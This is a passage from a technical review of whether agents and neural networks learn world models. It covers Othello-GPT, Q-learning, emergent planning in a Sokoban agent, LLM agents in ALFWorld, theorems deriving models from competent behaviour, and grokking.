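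### New tasks

If a model's internal state records only that a walker is somewhere between the two ends, further training cannot recover from that state whether the walker is at position 3. More generally, a state that merges several situations cannot support a new task that depends on the differences it has lost. But a network may keep more information than its training task requires, and a transformer can still use the full record in its input.

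Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested how well their networks learned three new tasks about the Othello board: judging which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edges. None of these facts follows from the list of legal moves alone. The researchers compared networks that had first learned to predict moves with networks that learned only the new task.

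On the first task, the transformer trained on games was 95.6 per cent accurate, compared with 75.4 per cent for the untrained one. Training raised Mamba-2's accuracy from 82.1 to 97.0 per cent, but the simple recurrent network's only from 75.5 to 79.2 per cent. Most of the networks had therefore learned something about the board by predicting moves, and could use it for other purposes, even though the inductive bias probe showed only a weak tendency to rely on the board.

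Vafa, Chang and colleagues conclude that networks with better scores on their probe also do better on new tasks, but their published figures suggest the opposite. They combine the two scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), which is higher for better scores, and report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between this ratio and the results on the three tasks, but leave out the signs. Of the five networks trained on games, the simple recurrent network has the highest ratio and the lowest accuracy on all three tasks. Across all ten trained and untrained networks, the correlation between the ratio and accuracy on the edge task is −0.96, largely because the untrained recurrent network has by far the highest ratio and the lowest accuracy. A high ratio is therefore no evidence that a network will learn new tasks about the board well.

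## Acting well without predicting what happens next

A value-equivalent model still predicts the next state, though its prediction may be wrong. In *model-free* reinforcement learning, the agent records how good each action has been in each situation and usually picks the best one, without storing or predicting where its actions lead.

### Learning the value of actions

One standard method of this kind is Q-learning, which Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, cover in textbook form. For each state s and action a, the agent stores a number Q(s, a). This estimates the reward the agent will collect if it takes a in s and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, the agent receives a reward r, observes the new state s′ and corrects the stored number:

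Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is the highest value stored for any action a′ in the new state s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of how good the action was, and α determines how far the agent moves the old estimate towards it. The agent makes this update after observing s′, so it never has to predict which state comes next.

Suppose an agent moves around a three-by-three grid with a solid block in the middle:

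| Start | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| F | block | Goal |
| E | D | C |

Every open cell has two open neighbours, so the agent always has two possible moves. It earns one point for reaching the goal, which ends the run. All stored values start at zero, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. If the agent happens to take the short route through A and B, only the last move earns anything, so the value of moving down from B rises to 0.5. On the next run, the move from A leads to a cell whose best value is now 0.5, so the value of that move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Further runs carry the information back to the start.

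| Runs along the short route | Right from Start | Right from A | Down from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Very many | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

If the agent also tries the other moves often enough, the value of moving down from Start settles at 0.656. The agent then goes right because 0.81 is more than 0.656. It only compares these numbers, and its table doesn't record that moving right leads to A. An outsider could work out from 0.81 = 0.9² that the goal is three moves away, and some theorems show that much more can be recovered from agents that can pursue many goals.

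### A blocked corridor

Suppose someone then puts a barrier between A and B. The stored values haven't changed, so the agent moves to A and walks into the barrier. It stays at A and earns nothing, which lowers the value of moving right only slightly, from 0.9 to 0.855. Going back to Start has a value of 0.729, so the agent hits the barrier four more times before it turns back. The value of moving right from Start is still 0.81, so the agent returns to A. If it always takes the move with the higher value, and continues to E when the two moves from F tie, it hits the barrier seven times in all and reaches the goal on its twentieth move.

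A planner with a map can search for a new route as soon as it knows about the barrier. It reaches the goal in five moves if someone deletes the blocked connection from its map, or eight if it has to discover the barrier by walking into it once.

The planner's advantage depends on finding out when its world model is wrong. In 1990, Sutton proposed Dyna, a design for agents that learn a world model as they act and use it to plan. *Worksheet 9* (2019), a university exercise sheet, reproduces a textbook experiment in which a maze changes after 1,000 steps and blocks the path of such agents. An agent with a bonus for exploring did better than one without it, both before and after the change.

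### The world as its own model

A robot may not need a map if it can look at its surroundings whenever it has to decide something. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, argued that such a robot can use the world itself as its model. He proposed building intelligent systems from "activity producers" that run in parallel, each connected directly to the world through perception and action, rather than from units that process information and pass representations to one another. For example, one activity producer could turn the robot away from anything close to it while another made it wander. Neither would need a floor plan, and the robot could avoid a chair that someone had just moved because it would sense the chair in its new place. Brooks reported that robots built this way operated without supervision in ordinary offices.

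Brooks later said that critics often thought he rejected all representation, according to a historical study also called *Intelligence without Representation*. The study quotes him as saying that traditional AI had come to expect an objective model of the world that identifies individual things and tracks them over time.

His approach works when the robot can sense whatever its next action depends on. It would not be enough in the grid if the agent could see only the neighbouring cells, because both directions look open from Start and the agent would have to remember that one of them is blocked further on.

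### A predictor that nobody trained to predict

In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) trained an agent that received a real observation at each step only with a certain probability. Otherwise it received a substitute, which a second network produced from the previous observation and the agent's last action. The agent had no signal indicating which kind it had received. Freeman and colleagues trained both networks together to earn as much reward as possible, and never rewarded the second one for predicting the next observation accurately.

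In one simulated task, the agent moves a cart to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. It usually succeeded even when it saw only a tenth of the real observations. To find out what the second network had learned, the researchers trained new agents entirely on that network's output, then tested them on the original task. Some of these agents could swing the pole up and balance it for a while, especially if the network came from an agent that had seen only about 3 to 5 per cent of the observations. When observations were frequent, the agent didn't need a predictor, and none emerged.

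The predictors were useful but incomplete. One predicted that the pole would come to rest at a slant. In a grid world with apples to collect and fires to avoid, a typical network learned what happens when the agent moves down or right, but not up or left. In a racing game, the predictor tended to ignore the car's forward motion unless a turn was in view, yet the agent could still drive with 70 per cent of the real frames missing.

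Freeman and colleagues also explain why a wrong model can be good enough. A simplified version of the pole task, in which the pole is already almost upright, shows the reason. Gravity makes the pole tip faster the further it leans, with an acceleration of a times its angle. The agent pushes back with k times the angle plus c times the speed at which the angle changes:

acceleration = (a − k) × angle − c × speed

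The pole returns to upright if k is greater than a and c is greater than zero. For a one-metre pole, a is about 10, and for a half-metre pole, it is about 20. An agent that models a one-metre pole as half a metre long might choose k = 25, which balances the real pole even though the model's forecasts of how it falls would be very inaccurate. If the agent instead models the pole as two metres long, for which a is about 5, it might choose k = 7 and let the real pole fall.

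These experiments used small networks and simple simulations, but they show that pressure to act well can produce a predictor.

### Practising prediction

More recent research trains language models to predict what they will observe after an action, in the hope that they will choose better actions. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested whether any benefit comes from the content of those predictions. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, in two text-based environments. ALFWorld has household tasks, such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin, and ScienceWorld has elementary science tasks.

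In the ordinary version of this training, the model reads the situation and the action, writes a prediction, and receives a reward if the prediction is similar enough to the real next observation. The researchers compared it with two controls. In the first, the target was a real observation that belonged to a different situation. In the second, a virtual coin flip decided the reward. The results for ALFWorld, where the agent could choose from a list of allowed actions, were as follows:

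| Training | Correct predictions | Success on one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True next observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison between true and mismatched observations in ScienceWorld, and in ALFWorld with a different training method. Across the three comparisons, mismatched observations lowered prediction accuracy by 15.3 to 61.6 percentage points, but lowered success on one attempt by only 0.51 to 2.75 points. The smallest difference in success comes from ScienceWorld, where no version of the agent succeeded even 2 per cent of the time, so a large difference wasn't possible. The ALFWorld results are more informative. When the agents had to write their own actions without a list,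 those trained on mismatched observations succeeded 14.5 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for those trained on true ones.

Much of the improvement probably has little to do with knowledge of the environment. With the list, the untrained agent failed to produce an action that the environment would carry out in 63 per cent of its steps. After any of the three kinds of training, the failure rate was below 20 per cent. The trained agents also spent far less time repeating actions. But the rewards did matter, because even with mismatched targets, success fell when the researchers shuffled the rewards among the model's predictions for the same situation.

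The experiment does not show that the agents acted without a world model. They may have learned a good deal about kitchens before this training, and an agent's written predictions may not reflect everything that influences its actions. One agent trained on mismatched observations wrote that the microwave would not heat an apple, then tried it anyway and succeeded.

### Using predictions to judge actions

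*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction differently in the same two environments. It trains a separate world model alongside the agent, on the observations that follow the agent's actions. At each training step, the agent proposes four actions and carries out the first. The world model predicts what would follow each action, and a third network, the *critic*, estimates the chance of eventual success from each predicted result. Training then makes the agent more likely to choose the action with the highest estimate. To reduce the effect of bad estimates, the method gives more weight to the kinds of comparison that recent real attempts have confirmed. The predictions also help train the critic.

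After training, the agent acts without the world model. It succeeded on 87.5 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 52.9 per cent of ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 63.5 and 39.3 per cent for ordinary training with a similar number of real steps. To find out where the gain comes from, Gao and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which the predictions do not help train the critic, against several controls:

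| How training judges the proposed actions | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison of proposed actions | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| Action values learned directly, without predictions | 84.4% | 46.1% |
| Critic's value of the predicted next observation | 88.4% | 47.2% |
| The same, but the world model stops learning early | 76.3% | 38.7% |

The last row suggests that predictions help only if the world model keeps up with the new situations the agent reaches as it improves, though this row comes from a single training run and the others from three. But the method in the second row gets most of the benefit over the first without predictions. It uses a network but, like the table of action values in the grid, stores no transition rules. Its results varied considerably between runs, so its 1.1-point disadvantage in ScienceWorld is weak evidence that predictions are better.

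The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Che and colleagues tested whether an agent acts better because it has practised making correct predictions, and found that correctness contributed little. Gao and colleagues tested whether another network's predictions can help decide which of the agent's actions to encourage. They also added prediction practice to an agent's ordinary training, which raised success to 85.4 per cent in ALFWorld but did not help in ScienceWorld. They did not use mismatched observations as a control, so the gain in ALFWorld may have causes other than better predictions. Neither study looked inside the finished agents for a world model.

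### Plans inside a model-free agent

An agent trained without a world model may still develop something like one. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network has no separate component for predicting the next state, and it was not trained to make such predictions. Its memory has the same eight-by-eight layout as the board, and the network updates it three times before each move.

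Bush and colleagues define an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They trained linear probes on the activations at each square's position to predict from which direction the agent will next step onto that square, if ever, and in which direction it will next push a box off it, if ever. These probes did far better than probes that received only the board. Together, the predictions for all squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

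The agent's planned paths seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first route was blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the paths better predicted what it went on to do. During training, the agent began to solve more puzzles with this extra time as its plans became easier to read.

To test whether the agent uses the plans, the researchers built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. As in the Othello-GPT experiments, they moved the activations along directions that the probes had identified, towards "never" on the short route and towards the appropriate move at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they moved the activations by a similar amount in random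 directions.

| Layer | Agent's route | Agent's route, random | Box's route | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits changed how the agent solved whole puzzles, not just its next move, so the agent uses its encoding of where it and the boxes will go. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which a plan changed for the better. The probes also detect only what will happen if the agent follows its plan, so they do not show that it could predict the effect of every move from every position, as a complete model of Sokoban would.

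In some further examples, the Sokoban agent seemed to make new plans when walls appeared or disappeared, a kind of change that the table of action values handled badly. Part of the difference is that the Sokoban network sees the whole board at every step, so a new wall immediately changes its input, while the agent in the grid knows only which cell it is in. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan without a model.

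## Theorems that derive a model from competence

An agent can succeed at one task without predicting where its actions lead. Several theorems assume stronger kinds of success and conclude that the system is, has or contains a model of its environment. The assumptions and the meaning of "model" vary widely between theorems.

### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. The title of their 1970 paper claims that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their regulator responds to the state of a system with an action, and the state and the action together produce an outcome. The regulator is good if the outcome varies as little as possible. They measured this variation by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same.

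Suppose the weather outside a greenhouse is cold, mild or warm. The greenhouse stays at 20 degrees if its heater runs high in cold weather, low in mild weather and not at all in warm weather. A regulator that sometimes chose "low" in cold weather would make the temperature vary. More generally, if a regulator picks at random between two actions that have different outcomes in the same state, always taking one of them would lower the entropy of the outcomes. If the two actions have the same outcome, picking at random doesn't raise the entropy, but Conant and Ashby exclude such regulators as unnecessarily complex. The remaining good regulators take one fixed action in each state.

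Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model. *General agents contain world models* objects that the mapping may send every state to the same action. If the greenhouse is so well insulated that "low" keeps it at 20 degrees in any weather, a heater stuck on "low" is a perfect regulator, and its "model" does not distinguish cold weather from warm. Even a more varied mapping does not predict what the system will do next. Virgo and colleagues add that the proof does not support the word "every" in Conant and Ashby's title, because it leaves out unnecessarily complex regulators. The definition of "good" is also weak, since a greenhouse that is always at 50 degrees has zero entropy too.

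Control theory has a more rigorous result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976. Under the principle's conditions, if a controller perfectly cancels a certain class of disturbances, its internal structure must include a copy of the dynamics that generate them. For example, a controller that cancels a regular daily rise and fall in temperature must be able to produce such a rhythm itself. The copy covers only the source of the disturbances. Ruffini notes in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) that no equally general version exists for nonlinear systems.

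Ruffini proposes a theorem of this kind based on compression. A regulator is good if it makes the record of outcomes easier to compress, and Δ is the number of bits it saves compared with no regulation. The regulator contains a model of the world if knowing its program shortens the shortest description of the world's program, and M is the number of bits this saves. If shorter programs are more probable to begin with, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the outcomes, is at most C × 2^(M − Δ), where C is a constant. When Δ is 20 bits and M is only 5, that probability is at most C/32,768. Successful regulation is therefore evidence that the regulator and the world share information, but a regulator whose program includes a description of the world that it never uses would also count as containing a model.

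### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues drop the requirement that the regulator resemble the system. In their version, time passes in steps and nothing happens at random. A situation combines a state of the regulator with a state of the environment, and an observer chooses which situations count as good. The regulator succeeds if there is a group of good situations that it and the environment never leave once they are in it.

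Suppose a room warms by one degree per step while its heater is on and cools by one degree while it is off. After each step, a thermostat switches the heater off at 21 degrees or above and on at 19 or below, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the heater is on and the room is at 20 degrees, the following situations repeat forever:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | on | off | off | on | on |
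| Temperature | 20 | 21 | 20 | 19 | 20 |

In this cycle, the room is at 19 or 20 degrees whenever the heater is on. An observer can therefore interpret the thermostat's "on" state as a belief that the temperature is 19 or 20, and its "off" state as a belief that it is 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a sensible person's would. A person who knew that the room was at 19 or 20 and that the heater was on would expect 20 or 21 next. If the thermometer then shows 21, the heater goes off, and the new belief, 20 or 21, is compatible with that reading. The reading would justify the more precise belief that the temperature is 21, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget.

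The general proof uses the same translation. The situation never leaves the group if and only if the attributed beliefs always update consistently. Since every situation in the group is good, the beliefs also always imply that the goal is met.

The theorem shows that an observer can interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its real environment, but it does not require this interpretation. A different group of situations gives different beliefs, and a simpler model may fit the same behaviour. Virgo and colleagues' extreme example is a doorstop, which has only one state and so always "believes" that the door is in one of the acceptable positions. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue. Conant and Ashby had concluded that engineers should always begin by building a model of the system they want to control, but Virgo and colleagues do not think their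 own theorem implies this.

### Adapting to changed conditions

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that has to do well after many different changes to its environment. The agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a score, called its utility. The decision must not affect the environment, so the setup covers prediction tasks but not navigation. The best decision must also depend on how the environment's variables are distributed.

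The changes are interventions that set a variable to some value or transform it by a fixed rule, such as swapping "on" and "off", and random mixtures of these. If an agent decides optimally under all such changes, its decisions are enough to identify the causal structure and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. This holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how widely the utility varies but never its average.

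The warning lights X and Y, which match in 90 per cent of log entries, illustrate the proof. The log is the same whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Suppose an agent can't see either light and earns a point for correctly predicting whether Y is on. It knows that an engineer will either switch X on, with probability q, or switch Y off.

If X causes Y, the chance that Y is on is 0.9q, so the agent should change its prediction from "off" to "on" when q passes 5/9 (about 0.56). If Y causes X, switching X on has no effect on Y, so the chance is only 0.5q and "off" is always at least as good a prediction as "on". An outsider who raises q and notes where the prediction changes can calculate the 0.9 from that point. Richens and Everitt give an algorithm that searches for such critical mixtures and uses them to reconstruct the whole causal model. An agent that had learned only from the log could not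 reliably make the right predictions for both machines.

If the agent changes its prediction only at q = 0.6, the outsider will estimate 0.83 instead of 0.9. Just before that point, the agent is right 46 per cent of the time when it could be right 54 per cent of the time, so its *regret*, the expected score it loses by not deciding optimally, is 0.08. Richens and Everitt prove that when regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, though the recovered model may omit weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

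In this theorem, an outsider recovers a causal model from the agent's decisions across all the changes. How much this implies about the agent before the changes depends on how the agent adapts. If it had to retrain on new data after every change, its original state might contain much less than the outsider can recover from the full set of decisions.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* extends the approach to agents whose actions change the environment. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and rules that do not change over time. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. For this theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of the probability that each action, taken in each state, leads to each possible next state. A record of the current state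 alone, like the board in Othello-GPT, would not be enough because it does not predict what actions do.

The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either immediately, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form sequences, and the agent achieves a composite goal by completing any one of several sequences. In one example, a robot can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *goal depth* n is the number of simple goals in the longest sequence.

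For an agent with *failure rate* δ, the chance of achieving any goal up to depth n must be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable chance. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 60 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 54 per cent of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent does not choose its actions at random.

To recover P, an outsider gives the agent goals that force it to choose between two incompatible outcomes. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability 0.7 on each push and then closes by itself. The robot also has two buttons, A and B, that do not affect the door. Its goal is either to press A first and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or to press B first and then have it open more than k times. The robot cannot influence whether a push opens the door, so all it can do is press the button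 for the more likely result and then push the door ten times.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | B |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | B |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | A |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | A |

The robot changes from B to A at k = 7. The algorithm subtracts one half from 7 and divides by the number of pushes, 10, which gives an estimate of 0.65. The outsider needs only the robot's first action for each k and never has to watch the door. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must also switch at 7. One with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, because its second-best choice is good enough when the two chances are fairly close.

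With more pushes, the share of openings varies less, so the switching point reveals P more precisely. The paper uses a standard inequality (Chebyshev's) to limit how far this point can be from the average number of openings. Each push adds two steps to the goal, one for the action and one for its result, and the button adds another, so ten pushes need a goal depth of 21. In terms of goal depth, the error in the recovered probability is at most

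√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.5, the bound takes these values:

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ = 0.1 | Failure rate δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The bound of 0.75 is uninformative because an estimate of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. But an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one still reveals P to within 0.07 if it maintains that rate on goals of depth 1,000. Long goals therefore matter more than a low failure rate.

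The bound is much weaker than it looks for rare events. If P is 0.001, δ is 0.1 and n is 1,000, the error can be about 0.0015, which is more than P itself, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen at all. If an action's result is certain, the bound is zero, and short goals are enough.

Older theorems, such as one by the statistician Leonard Savage, also derive a model from behaviour. They show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality acts as if it maximized expected utility under some set of beliefs, which can be false. *General agents contain world models* instead assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so the probabilities its algorithm recovers are approximately the true ones. If the agent only acts consistently with its own beliefs, the same algorithm recovers those beliefs, even if they are false.

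The recovered model also leaves out some causal facts that the theorem of Richens and Everitt would reveal. If two variables in the environment's state change at the same moment, the transition probabilities describe how both respond to an action but may not show whether one causes the other. An agent can plan perfectly without knowing this, but may need to know it after someone tampers with one of the variables.

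### Immediate goals and a test of the algorithm

For goals of depth 1, the bound on the error is infinite. A separate theorem in *General agents contain world models* shows that this is not just a weakness of the proof. The theorem covers agents that are optimal for every goal they must achieve with their next step, but may fail at anything longer. The behaviour of such an agent can't be used to bound any individual transition probability.

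To prove this, suppose an agent presses A rather than B when its goal is to light a lamp at the next step. Pressing A is optimal whether A and B both light the lamp 10 per cent of the time or both do so 90 per cent of the time. More generally, any behaviour is optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects, and P can have any value in such an environment. The agent's choice still gives some information about the environment, since it indicates that A is no worse than B, but such comparisons are not enough to simulate what will happen.

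The paper tests a simplified version of the recovery algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and the algorithm then queried it with either-or goals. At a maximum depth of 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.066 for those trained on 10,000. At a depth of 100, the errors were 0.156 and 0.032. Goals deeper than 100 hardly reduced the error, probably because what remained came from the agents' own mistakes.

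Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition for any failure rate below 1. The algorithm worked anyway because their average failure rate was low. This suggests that the method can work on real agents, whose abilities are uneven. But each agent learned an explicit world model and used it to plan, and the algorithm recovered that model from the agent's behaviour alone. The experiment therefore confirms that the algorithm can find a model that is known to be there, but it included no agents trained without one.

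### Random choices and hidden states

Many agents choose actions partly at random, and most cannot see the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both kinds of agent.

If the agent's choices are random, the outsider records how often it presses A or B for each k and looks for the point where A becomes more frequent. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin achieves every either-or goal at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet the outsider can learn nothing from its choices. The error bound is also larger. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is 0.12 with 50 pushes and 0.03 with 500, compared with 0.07 and 0.02 for agents that don't choose at random.

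Cifuentes also shows that the goals can be much simpler if the agent does not act randomly. The goal "at most seven openings in ten pushes" covers hundreds of possible sequences, but a choice between two sequences can be enough. Suppose the robot would rather bet on three openings in a row than on a single failure, but would rather bet on a single failure than on four openings in a row. If it is optimal, P³ is at least 1 − P and P⁴ is at most 1 − P, so P lies between 0.68 and 0.72. With such goals, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/√n.

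The result for hidden states holds even if all states look the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the proof's goals do not require skilful movement. An agent that wanders at random will eventually push the door ten times, and there is no penalty for taking a long time. The only real decision is the first one, between A and B, which requires knowing the probability that the door opens.

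This works because the goals refer to the true states of the environment, which the agent can't see, so it may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know any transition probabilities. The extension therefore shows that the proof does not depend on full observation, but we learn little from it about how an agent could keep track of a world it sees only in part. Cifuentes also warns that the theorem might fail if time mattered.

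*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires a low average failure rate rather than success at every goal, which is closer to the conditions of the experiment. The proof treats each goal as a bet. If one side of a bet wins with a probability of 0.8 and the other with 0.2, an agent that picks the wrong side a tenth of the time has a failure rate of 0.075 on that bet. A low failure rate therefore limits how often the agent can pick the wrong side when the other is much more likely to win. Near-even bets reveal little, because picking the wrong side barely raises the failure rate.

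A limit on the average failure rate is easier to satisfy, but it guarantees less. In the 2025 theorem, sufficiently deep goals make the error arbitrarily small for any δ below 1, but Nayebi's bound on the average error never falls below the average failure rate, however deep the goals are. An agent could know nine-tenths of the transitions well and be badly wrong about the rest. Nayebi also shows that even perfectly recovered transition probabilities do not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion, for the same reason that a drug trial cannot show which patients the drug saved.

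### From a recoverable model to an internal one

*General agents contain world models* concludes that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, meaning that no training method avoids the difficulty of learning how the environment works. Model-free training could still produce an agent that is good at many long goals, but an outsider could then recover a model from it. The conclusion applies only to agents that meet the condition, and success at ordinary tasks does not show that an agent does. The agent in the three-by-three grid always reached its one goal, but its table had no entries for any other. A household robot might fetch and carry reliably without ever having to bet on how many times a door will open.

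An agent that fails at the goals may still know its environment well but plan badly. In that case, the algorithm can miss knowledge that a probe would find.

The theorems also don't show how an agent that meets the condition works internally. Like the route planner that stores only a table of next junctions, such an agent might look up the best action for each goal and history. The algorithm would still recover the transition probabilities, even though the agent never calculates them. *General agents contain world models* acknowledges that it does not prove that agents use the model in any specific way, such as for planning.

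The paper nevertheless claims that the activations of a sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model, because its policy is a function of those activations. This is true only in a weak sense. The policy covers the agent's responses to all goals, but the activations at any one moment only have to determine the next action for the current goal. The algorithm combines answers to many separate queries, and the proof does not require the agent to hold all that information at once.

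The paper also argues that intervening on an agent's representations to show that it has a world model risks circular reasoning because, according to Richens and Everitt, an agent that adapts correctly to interventions must already have a causal model. But researchers measure whether the agent adapts, so they don't have to assume that it will.

Nayebi comes closer to a conclusion about internal states by considering an agent that has only partial observations and bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose a robot has seen someone put a charger in either the left or the right drawer. If it opens the left drawer, it will find the charger with a probability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. A robot whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way in both, or choose its bet at random with the same probabilities. Its average failure rate over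 the two cases is then 0.44, however it bets. A robot that does better must have a memory that differs between the cases, and its bets must depend on that difference.

The agent therefore has to encode and use certain distinctions, which is a stronger requirement than recoverability. But it does not have to organize them the way the world is organized. A complete recording of everything the robot has seen would also distinguish the two cases, even if it kept a separate entry for every irrelevant detail. The robot also does not have to remember which drawer the charger is in if no bet depends on it.

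## When training favours learning the generating process

A robot that keeps a complete recording and one that remembers only which drawer holds the charger can make equally good bets. Which of these two mechanisms training produces depends on the network, the training method and the data.

### The compression argument

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit. Storing a million symbols of its output one by one takes a million bits. Someone who knows the cycle has to store only the random digits, about 333,000 bits, and a short description of the cycle. A network too small to hold the whole sequence could still predict two thirds of it perfectly by learning the cycle.

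Yildirim and Paul apply similar reasoning to language models, which are too small to store all their training text. A world model is a good way to compress it because it describes a domain with a few variables and the ways they depend on one another. But Yildirim and Paul offer this only as speculation, since there are many ways to compress a dataset. For the sequence above, n-gram tables are one alternative:

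| Method | Bits for a million symbols |
|---|---|
| Store every symbol | 1,000,000 |
| Predict from the last symbol | 918,000 |
| Predict from the last two symbols | 667,000 |
| Predict from the last three symbols | 333,000 |
| Follow the cycle | 333,000 |

A table that looks back one or two symbols is smaller but doesn't fully capture the cycle. One that looks back three predicts as well as knowing the cycle, because three symbols are always enough to work out the position in it. But this table needs six entries, while the process has only three states. For example, 001 and 101 have separate entries, although a random digit follows both. Training favours merging such entries only if keeping them separate puts the network at a disadvantage.

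### From memorization to a compact algorithm

A network can also find a compact solution when it has ample capacity to memorize its training data. In 2022, Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation such as division modulo 97. The networks soon fit the training entries perfectly but failed on the rest of the table. When training continued, in one case for about a thousand times as many steps, they began to predict the remaining entries correctly. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization *grokking*.

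In 2023, Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had learned addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after division by 113. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 entries in the full table. Each answer takes about 6.8 bits, so storing the training entries takes about 26,000 bits. At the 0.8 bits per parameter reported in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, that would require about 33,000 parameters. The network had more than 200,000, enough to memorise its training entries, but it still learned something like the Clock algorithm, which adds numbers by turning dials. Turning a dial with 113 marks has the same structure as addition modulo 113, so the network arguably contains a model of the process that produced the table.

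The algorithm began to form while the network was still failing on new sums. It eventually replaced memorization because of *weight decay*, a common training technique that pulls every weight towards zero and so penalizes large weights. Memorization is quicker to learn, but its penalty grows with each stored answer, while the algorithm's stays the same however many sums it covers. Once the algorithm worked, weight decay removed the memorized answers. Networks in this study did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty, although other researchers have seen grokking without one.

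The amount of data matters for the same reason. Suppose each memorized answer takes one unit of the network's resources and the algorithm takes 2,000. Memorizing then takes fewer units than the algorithm with 1,000 training examples, but more with 3,000. Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2023 by taking networks that had grokked and training them further on a much smaller set of examples. As the researchers had predicted, the networks went back to memorizing and lost their accuracy on new sums.

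These tables are an unusually favourable case because one short rule covers every entry and the network trains on each example thousands of times. No single short rule covers ordinary text, so a language model may learn a compact algorithm for one part of its data and rely on stored examples for another.

### Why many tasks favour a shared representation

Zhang and colleagues prove when a preference for simple solutions leads a network to recover latent variables. They treat all variables as binary, with values of 1 and −1. Any function of such variables is a sum of products of them, with suitable coefficients. For example, the larger of x₁ and x₂ is

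½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂

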